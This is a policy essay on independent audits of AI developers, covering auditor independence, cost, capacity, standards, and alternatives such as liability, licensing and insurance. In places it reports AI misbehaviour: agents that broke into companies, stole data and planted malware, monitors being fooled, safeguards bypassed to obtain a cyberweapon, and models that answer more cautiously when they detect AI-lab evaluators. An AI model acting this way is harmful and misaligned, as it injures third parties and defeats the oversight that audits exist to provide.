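METR and Transluce need the companies to invite them back, even though they don't depend on the companies' fees. METR's reports are valuable largely because it sees things that other people can't, and donors presumably support it partly for that reason. There are so few frontier developers that losing access to even one would be a serious setback.

METR itself provides the best evidence that concern about future access affects its work. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR writes that it was "consciously aware" that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced its decisions while drafting, editing and redacting. METR stands by its substantive claims, and its candour is admirable, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

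Gyges adds that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR also uses model access and free tokens from AI companies for research and engineering, not only for assessments, so if a company cut it off, it would lose those resources as well as invitations to assess models.

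The record so far gives some reason for optimism, because METR has twice reported bad news about a developer and kept its access. It reported that it could fool Anthropic's monitors, and Anthropic later gave it deeper access. METR also published an unflattering account of OpenAI's agents in August, and OpenAI signed another agreement with it in November.

However, both companies were under heavy public pressure to accept scrutiny, and METR's main conclusions didn't give either of them a strong reason to withdraw a product. Independence matters most when an assessor thinks a company should delay a valuable model, and none of these reports tested it in that situation. The record also omits any organisation that companies didn't invite because they expected it to be too critical.

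Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access. Deep access and independence conflict less if the company can't withdraw the access. A developer could sign a multi-year contract that it couldn't cancel over an unwelcome finding, or a law could give investigators a right to enter after a serious incident. A government agency could also receive each assessor's private report and compare it with the public one to see whether the assessor or the company had softened anything important.

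## Cost, capacity and the lack of agreed standards

METR can work without a fee because donors support it, and it chooses which companies to assess. If a law requires annual audits, someone has to pay for them, enough qualified people have to be available to do them, and there has to be some agreement on what counts as a pass. For large developers, cost is the least serious of these problems and the lack of standards is the most serious.

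### What an outside check costs

*Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists some of the few published prices. It comes from BSI, a British certification company that plans to assess AI systems under the EU's AI Act but didn't yet have approval when it issued the list. For a company with up to ten sites, BSI charges an application fee of €6,535 and at least €2,720 a year to maintain the certificate. It also charges €2,390 a day to review a quality management system and €4,356 a day, for at least three days, to review technical documents, data and models. If each review took five days, the first year would cost about €43,000, or €36,500 after BSI's 15% discount for small firms. Most makers of high-risk systems won't pay these fees, because the Act lets them assess themselves.

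The much larger figures in political debate mostly reflect the cost of preparing for a check. In 2021 the Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. It drew on a study by CEPS, a Brussels research institute, which objected. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains that the institute had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up an entirely new quality management system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The think tank had probably added the top figure to the annual one. The paper's author stood by the calculation, according to Tech Monitor. €400,000 is a reasonable maximum for the first year, but many companies already have such a system and would pay less.

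CEPS also objected to the think tank's claim that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. The think tank had assumed that compliance would add 17% to all spending on AI. CEPS had meant the 17% as an upper limit, for companies that didn't already meet any of the requirements, and expected only about 10% of AI systems to be subject to them.

Writers kept citing the €400,000 figure after the correction. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that a quality system would cost "at least €400,000", or 40% of the annual profit of a firm with a €10 million turnover and a 10% margin. Four years later, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cited both the €400,000 and the 17% as upper estimates. On CEPS's own figures, setting up the system would cost the firm in Voss's example between 19% and 33% of a year's profit, and maintaining it would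 cost about 7% a year. That is still a heavy burden for a small company, but an outside auditor's fee would be a small part of it.

The German AI Association puts the annual cost at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article that argues against the Act. At BSI's rates, €200,000 would buy about 46 days of technical review a year, which seems a lot for a typical product.

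Audits of frontier developers cost far more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their assurance level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. The lower estimates may already be too low, because METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of AI models just to help read the transcripts.

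The table compares what these checks would cost a small firm with $10 million in revenue and a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million. The fees are rounded assumptions based on the estimates above.

| Outside check | Assumed fee | Share of revenue, $10 million firm | Share of revenue, $500 million developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU assessment of one product | $50,000 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
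| Frontier audit, level 1 | $450,000 | 4.5% | 0.09% |
| Frontier audit, level 2 | $1 million | 10% | 0.2% |
| Frontier audit, level 3 or 4 | $3 million a year | 30% | 0.6% |

At a 10% profit margin, a level 2 audit would cost the small firm its entire profit for the year and the large developer 2% of its profit. As with the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, a fixed cost burdens the smallest companies most, and BSI's largest discount, 20%, does little to change that.

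Supporters of audits reply that revenue thresholds spare small firms, as they do in Illinois. But thresholds don't help a start-up whose customers won't buy without a certificate, and the EU's high-risk rules depend on what a system does rather than on its maker's size. Desai, whose company sells AI assessments, accepts that there will be gaps across the market if smaller firms can't afford assurance.

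Automation could reduce the cost. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes software that turns requirements of the AI Act into tests that run before each release. On one chatbot, it reproduced every finding of a 72-hour manual audit in 18 hours. At BSI's hourly rate of €545, that would cut the bill from about €39,000 to €10,000. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures the software flagged, so most of the remaining cost would be for human review. The pass marks also came from experts' opinions, because the Act requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy without giving numbers.

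One chatbot is weak evidence, but it makes sense that software is good at repeating a known test after every update. Software can't replace an interview with a safety engineer who thinks a launch was rushed. Brundage and colleagues add that the savings may disappear if auditors respond to greater risks by spending more on computing power.

### Who would do the work

The governor of Illinois signed the law in July 2026 and compulsory audits start in January 2028, which gives the market about 18 months to prepare. The audits would need fewer people than the debate suggests. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study one kind of risk. A compliance audit would also have to cover biology, computer security and the company's internal controls, so it might take twice as many people for the same time. Assuming it does, and if the law covers eight developers, the audits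 would need 32 person-years a year, or 96 people at once if they all ran in the same four months.

The large accounting firms employ hundreds of thousands of people, but it is hard to find 96 auditors who understand how companies train and secure frontier models and who don't work for those companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors can't check a specialist's work unless their own team includes the same kind of specialist. By this standard, a team of 12 might be too small.

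In 2022 *Who Audits the Auditors?* listed 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. But only a few specialist groups, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Redwood Research and Goodfire, have had or arranged deep access to a frontier developer. If we include the Big Four accounting firms and the more technical certification companies, perhaps 10 to 20 organisations could contribute to an Illinois audit, though probably none could do all of it alone today.

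*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) says that accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written rules but would have to add frontier AI expertise to their methods. Specialist labs have that expertise but test models rather than certify compliance. The article also says that many of these labs have research relationships with developers and that this is "the one arrangement the statute forbids." That overstates the ban, because the Act bars financial interests, not research relationships. Illinois should settle before 2028 whether $400,000 of free model use counts as a financial interest.

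Accounting firms have conflicts too. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the law, said people broadly expected developers to be able to use the Big Four, according to askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. But PwC, one of the four, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, which would make it an awkward choice to audit OpenAI.

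Joint teams are the obvious solution, and Brundage and colleagues recommend them. But they warn that it can become unclear who is responsible when several organisations share an audit, so one organisation should have to sign the conclusion and answer for it. They also suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

Legal risk could shrink the supply of auditors. A firm that earns $1 million from an audit might be sued over a disaster that cost billions, or by a developer whose share price fell after a bad report. It might sensibly turn down the riskiest developers, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but they want at least one of the developer and the auditor to remain liable.

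The market for ordinary AI certificates is growing faster. ANAB, an American accreditation body, first accredited a certifier for the main international standard on AI management in September 2024, according to Sensiba, a Californian accounting firm that was itself accredited the following May. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that another accounting firm joined the list last summer. These firms can assess whether a software company manages AI in an orderly way, but few would claim to know whether a frontier model could help make a pathogen.

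### Europe's shortage of medical-device assessors

The EU's stricter rules for medical devices required more assessors than were available. The EU adopted the rules in 2017, partly in response to the PIP breast-implant scandal, and made every notified body (an organisation that assesses devices) apply for approval again. When the rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 bodies had approval, compared with more than 50 under the old rules a few years earlier.

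Manufacturers had to get new certificates even for devices they had sold for years. By October 2022 they had filed about 8,000 applications and received fewer than 2,000 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found to be unsafe. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others.

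Under the EU's system, a shortage of qualified assessors led to delays. Illinois won't have a queue like this, because it has only a handful of developers to audit and no official body that approves auditors. But without an approval requirement, a developer that couldn't find a good auditor could hire a mediocre one. The delays are more likely to recur in Europe, where AI in medical devices and other regulated products will need notified bodies that can assess both the product and the AI.

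### What the different standards check

Many standards documents for AI exist, but they serve different purposes, and few specify when an auditor should fail a system.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to have policies, assess its risks and make named people responsible. An outside certifier can check that it does so. For a maker of résumé-screening software, the certifier would check that the company has a procedure for finding and correcting bias and follows it, but the standard sets no limit on how biased the software may be.

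The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, is voluntary guidance. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and suggests what to consider in each. The software company could use it to decide which groups of applicants might be harmed and how to measure that harm. NIST doesn't issue certificates for following the framework, and a company can't pass or fail it.

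A pass-or-fail test needs a number, a method and a consequence. For example, a rule might bar a company from selling software that screens applicants if, among at least 1,000 applicants, any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Two auditors who apply such a rule to the same data should reach the same answer, even if the rule is badly designed.

One product can go through more than one kind of check. According to CFO Dive, KPMG received ISO 42001 certification in November 2025, and one of its AI tools earned a certificate called AIUC-1 in August 2026. KPMG (2026) announced that the tool underwent more than 900 technical tests for AIUC-1, including attempts to trick it with hidden instructions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which is behind AIUC-1, also arranges insurance for AI agents. An insurer has more reason than most certifiers to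 want the tests to predict losses, because it may have to pay for those losses.

The accounting profession is now building on this certificate. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over its information systems. The offering also includes new technical tests every quarter. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) describes it as a review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The partners are still piloting it and expect a full launch in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A draft update of the SOC 2 criteria is also open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

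This is progress for companies that buy AI agents and worry about leaked data or invented answers. It does much less for the Illinois audits, which concern catastrophic risks. The market has first developed standards for the risks that paying customers face themselves.

In 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to turn the AI Act's broad requirements into detailed technical standards by April 2025. A year after that deadline, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) still cited the standards on data governance and cybersecurity as drafts, although the high-risk rules were then due to apply in August. The EU has since postponed those rules. The delay in the standards matters most for makers of biometric systems, whose right to assess their own systems largely depends on them.

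California passed its law on independent verification organisations only in September 2026, and its working groups still have to write the standards. Illinois has no such process. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Illinois legislators that the bill created "an impossible compliance burden" because these audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, according to anintent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*. New York's legislature first passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

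"Impossible" overstates the difficulty of checking a developer's conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it promised. NetChoice's objection is much stronger when an auditor has to judge whether a model is safe.

### How two good auditors could disagree

Suppose a chatbot meets a standard if it gives dangerous help on fewer than 1% of test questions. Two competent auditors test the same chatbot with the same 1,000 questions and agree on which answers are dangerous. The chatbot has a 0.5% chance of giving dangerous help each time it answers one of these questions.

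The first auditor asks each of the 1,000 questions once. About five answers are dangerous, a rate of 0.5%, so the chatbot passes. The second asks each question ten times, because an attacker could do the same, and counts a question as failed if any of the ten answers is dangerous. If each answer independently has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, the chance that a question fails is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. About 49 questions fail, so the chatbot fails the second audit.

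Both reports would be accurate, because the standard didn't specify how many attempts to allow. The right number depends on whether the rule is meant to protect against a careless user or a determined attacker. Auditors can also disagree because they choose different measures, as with the two definitions of fairness in the COMPAS dispute.

The chatbot may behave differently for the two auditors. Krywko describes a Transluce study from August 2026 that gave frontier models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI labs more cautiously. An evaluator using a developer's internal account might therefore see safer behaviour than the public does. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, so auditors may not notice the problem.

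Brundage and colleagues want funders to measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Before Illinois starts relying on one team's answer, two teams could separately audit the same model for about $1 million at level 1 prices, which is little compared with the cost of a failed audit regime. If they disagreed, the state could learn from the reasons what its auditing rules still needed to specify.

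Supporters reply that standards usually follow practice. Malackowski and Malackowski point to Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products that were burning down buildings, and to the Chicago Board of Trade, which created common grades for grain. The two writers co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if AI standards developed the same way. The history of financial auditing also supports the claim. The first British auditors worked without common accounting rules, and American auditors started counting stock in warehouses only after a fraud.

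This is a good argument for starting audits before the standards are complete. But early testers of electrical products could overheat a wire to see whether it caught fire, and they learned from fires that destroyed one building at a time. AI auditors have similar feedback on leaked data and biased hiring. They have very little on catastrophes, and getting more would require catastrophes to happen. For catastrophic risks, early audits could help establish agreed methods for checking a developer's conduct but might do little to settle how safe a model has to be.

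Standards also have to change as models do. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards encourage box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a lenient auditor. They suggest keeping the goals stable while auditors update the methods often. AIUC-1 already changes every quarter. That pace suits AI much better than Europe's process does, but a private company can also loosen a standard just as quickly.

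### Who supports compulsory audits

Audits are popular among experts. In spring 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, out of 92 they had invited. Almost all (98%) somewhat or strongly agreed that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models," one of 50 statements in the survey. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental work.) But the statement was about what companies should do, and someone could agree with it while opposing a law that requires audits.

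Auditors broadly favour mandatory audits, which would bring them more business. *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people in or close to the field and interviewed 10 more, and its first recommendation was to require independent audits against clearly defined standards.

In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 72% said independent experts should carry out safety tests on AI. That isn't quite the same as supporting a compulsory yearly audit, and people might answer differently if they had to consider an audit's cost or who would choose the auditor.

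This support helps explain why the Illinois House passed its law by 110 votes to 0, and it may make such laws harder to repeal, but it isn't evidence that audits work. Los Angeles's restaurant grades were also popular, and officials elsewhere copied them for years because of a fall in illness that the grades probably didn't cause.

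## Auditing compared with liability, licensing and direct rules

Audits could work fairly well and still not be the right main remedy, if another tool worked better. Governments can also make developers pay for damage, require a licence before release, ban particular uses, send in their own examiners, require insurance, or protect employees who report problems. The case for making audits the main remedy is stronger if these other tools depend on them.

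### How the alternatives work

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm without telling it how. In Burnat and Davidson's model, vendors who must pay for harm invest more in safety even when nobody can verify much beforehand. But liability still depends on a victim who knows what happened. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained that liability works poorly when a company can escape a lawsuit or can't afford to pay for the damage it causes.

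Compulsory insurance helps with the second problem. Suppose a start-up with $200 million in assets sells a system with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the start-up can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $200,000. If the law required it to buy $2 billion of cover, the insurer would expect to pay out $2 million a year and would charge at least that. A discount for safer systems would then give the start-up a reason to reduce the risk. American nuclear plants already have to carry about $500 million of private cover each.

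However, an insurer has to estimate the risk. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risk to base a policy on. Insurance is therefore one of the tools that most need audits.

Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which must persuade an official that a product is safe enough before releasing it. This can prevent disasters for which compensation would come too late. But the official relies on the same kinds of tests as an auditor, and those tests can't rule out rare failures. Officials may also be too cautious, since the public notices a harmful product they approved more than a useful one they delayed.

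With a ban or a fixed limit, regulators don't have to judge every product separately. Such rules are relatively easy to enforce, but lawmakers have to know in advance what to forbid, and they may forbid useful things too.

A company can't choose or dismiss government examiners, and they can demand its records. But the examiners still have to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors.

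Employees may know about problems that no outsider has thought to ask about. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of corporate frauds in industries where whistleblowers could claim a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% elsewhere. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but doesn't offer them a reward.

### A biased hiring tool

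The tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, according to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. One applicant found out by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The commission sued. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants, at most about $1,800 each on average.

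Age discrimination was already illegal, so the main problem was detecting it. The lawsuit depended on one applicant becoming suspicious. An auditor who compared rejection rates by age, or an examiner with access to the software's settings, would have found the rule quickly. New York's compulsory audits would have missed it because they cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

Audits and liability work well together here. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, notes that information from accountability measures can make it easier to bring cases. Licensing is a poor fit because the same software can produce different results for different employers and groups of applicants. A fixed limit on selection ratios would be more practical, but someone would still have to measure them.

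### A chatbot linked to a child's death

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and in May 2025 a judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its bots in November 2025. It settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

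The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, along with public criticism and pressure from officials, but the change came 21 months after Setzer died. An audit before release could have tested how the chatbot answered a distressed teenager over many conversations. But when a chatbot has millions of young users, even a failure too rare to show up in testing could harm some of them.

A direct rule can protect children without anyone having to measure that failure rate. California's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The governor vetoed it in October 2025. The bill would also have kept children from chatbots that helped them, and would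 have worked only if companies could tell who was a child.

### An agent that breaks into other companies

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield write that a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another, and nobody detected either incident at the time.

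Requiring a licence to release a model would have come too late in OpenAI's case, because the model that led the attack was an unreleased prototype. A rule requiring developers to physically disconnect hacking tests from the internet would have addressed the cause in both cases. An auditor or examiner could check compliance by inspecting the network, which is much easier than judging whether the model is safe.

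Victims could sue for the cost of repairs, but a company that never notices an intrusion can't sue over it. A duty to report would help. Unlike California's law, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if no one was hurt. Whistleblowers might also have helped at OpenAI, where several researchers had seen similar behaviour weeks before the breach.

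| Tool | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot and a child | Agent break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Finds the bias if its scope includes the right groups | Finds common failures but can miss rare ones | Can check that tests are isolated and monitored |
| Liability | Compensates applicants who discover the bias | Compensates families and may change the product | Compensates victims who notice the intrusion |
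| Licence before release | Can't predict results at each employer | Could block release until safeguards are ready | Doesn't cover unreleased models |
| Ban or fixed limit | Could forbid large gaps in selection rates | Prevents exposure if age checks work | Could forbid internet connections during hacking tests |
| Government examiners | Can demand unpublished hiring data | Can read complaints and conversation logs | Can inspect internal models and test systems |
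| Compulsory insurance | Pays successful claims | Pays if the company can't | Pays victims, and may reward better security |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps if staff know how the software is set up | Helps if staff have seen warning signs | Helps if staff have noticed earlier escapes |

Audits add most in the hiring case, where the law already forbids the harm and victims rarely have evidence. They add less in the other two cases, unless a rule first specifies what a chatbot may do with children or how a developer must isolate its tests. Audits also don't compensate the people harmed.

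### Surveillance that works as intended

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, so that its customers, mainly police forces, could identify a stranger from a picture. Its software ranked among the most accurate in NIST's 2021 tests. Greater accuracy makes Clearview more threatening to people who don't want strangers to be able to identify them. An audit of accuracy and racial bias could find nothing wrong and help the company sell its product.

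A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting scans of their faces, and it lets individuals sue. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under this law, and in 2022 the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States. In a separate case, Clearview couldn't afford to pay damages, so the settlement gave the people suing it a 23% stake in the company. Their compensation now depends on Clearview's success, which makes the settlement poorly suited to discouraging surveillance.

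The EU's AI Act bans the untargeted collection of face images to build recognition databases. An auditor could check whether a company obeys this ban, but lawmakers first had to decide that the practice was wrong.

### What the main camps propose

Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, want governments to license private verifiers. They argue that a system that relies on voluntary transparency "is not a safety system", because the public learned of the recent break-ins only when companies chose to disclose them. They expect compulsory verification to create a market that attracts engineers and evaluators, and eventually insurers. They compare verification with aviation, where Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a plane can fly. The 737 MAX weakens the comparison, because Boeing's own employees did much of the government's checking on that plane.

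Fathom also has an interest in the outcome. When it sponsored the first version of SB 813 in 2025, it estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as verifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025).

The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), subtitled "Moving Beyond Audits", objects that laws and voluntary codes are rapidly adopting audits while serious concerns about them remain unresolved. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called audits "a fairly weak foundation" because they leave under-resourced outsiders to police companies worth billions. The institute would rather make companies show that their systems do no harm than leave others to prove harm. METR's later work shows that a small nonprofit can learn important things about a very large company, but so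 far only when the company invites it to.

The Center for Democracy and Technology takes a middle position. It sees the appeal of outside assessment, but warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its support depends on who writes the rules and what they cover, so a law that requires audits would not necessarily win its support.

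Dario Amodei's plan for compulsory outside testing, backed by a government power to block releases, comes close to licensing. The Assembly committee quotes his proposal to model it on the Federal Aviation Administration and to test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The audits would matter because the government could block a release based on the evidence they supply.

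Others want to stop development, at least for a while. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They argued that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". A clean audit of one model wouldn't satisfy them, because it can't justify that much confidence. But they also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", so even a ban would need inspectors who could tell whether a company was secretly training a model.

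### Whether audits displace stronger rules

One worry is that politicians may feel they have done enough once they have required an audit. California's recent history partly supports this, though the weaker substitute there has usually been disclosure, not auditing. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of powerful models to have safeguards against critical harms. SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure, followed a year later. The Assembly committee notes that an earlier version of SB 53 required annual independent audits, as did earlier versions of bills on companion chatbots and healthcare AI. Legislators removed the requirement from all of them.

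The governor signed a milder chatbot law, SB 243, on the day he vetoed AB 1064. SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a chatbot isn't human if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Nobody can know whether he would have signed AB 1064 if SB 243 hadn't been available. Industry groups have also opposed compulsory audits, which suggests they don't see audits as an easy way to avoid regulation.

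Disclosure and audits can also lead to stronger rules. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic suggested in 2024 that the industry experiment with outside testing, and in 2026 it supported binding tests.

The danger is greater when a law gives a company legal protection for passing an audit. Under the first version of SB 813, from March 2025, a private body's certification of an AI system would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. The Senate committee called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a taxi company that notices serious faults in certified driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family couldn't have recovered damages from the taxi company or the developer.

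Supporters of such protection want to encourage companies to volunteer for scrutiny. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was seeking sponsors in other states and that the idea could spread because the federal government seemed unlikely to regulate AI. But the committee pointed out that verifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards, and a company using a certified product would have a reason not to look for faults.

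In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. This was a much smaller advantage, because a victim in an ordinary negligence case already has to produce evidence of carelessness. By January 2026 the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) no longer listed any legal protection among the bill's main provisions. TechNet, an industry group, then complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives".

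The final law doesn't shield audited companies from liability. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit under an approved standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Failing to meet one of those standards doesn't by itself make a company liable. If a certified chatbot encourages a child to self-harm and the family can prove that the developer was careless, the certification alone wouldn't defeat their lawsuit.

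| Version of SB 813 | Effect of the certificate or audit on the family's case |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The family loses unless the misconduct was intentional |
| April 2025 amendment | The court presumes that the developer took care, but the family's evidence can overcome this |
| September 2026 law | The court can consider the audit along with all the other evidence |

The enacted rule is sensible. A developer can use a thorough audit to show that it was careful, and a family can use the same audit to show that the developer ignored a warning. Companies have less reason to volunteer for an audit than under the original bill, but customers or insurers may still ask for one.

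### When the government withdrew two models

The US government also tests models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release.

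Anthropic gave the government an early look at its newest model and worked with it to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). On 12 June 2026, after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

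The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

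The restriction's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department's letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, but restricted every foreign national. The letter didn't specify which military uses the models made possible. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and people use Fable in much the same way.

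The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, and Fable was available again on 1 July. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks and cooperate more closely with the government. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* reported that Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the new and the previous safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were supposedly the reason for the order.

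No auditor could have stopped access to a model this quickly. If Sacks was right about the danger, the speed was valuable. But the government hadn't published criteria for withdrawing a model, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the decision was fair, and other developers couldn't tell what to avoid. Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to set standards and a process. Favouritism is also a concern, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting.

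The confidential framework that the administration completed in August hasn't solved this problem. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the framework as a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders still don't know which models it covers. In September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects to officials deciding in secret which ones companies can release.

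An independent audit could have helped with the factual dispute in June. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. An assessor could have tried the disputed method on both models and reported whether Fable was more dangerous. The government would still have needed a published rule for how much danger justified withdrawing a model.
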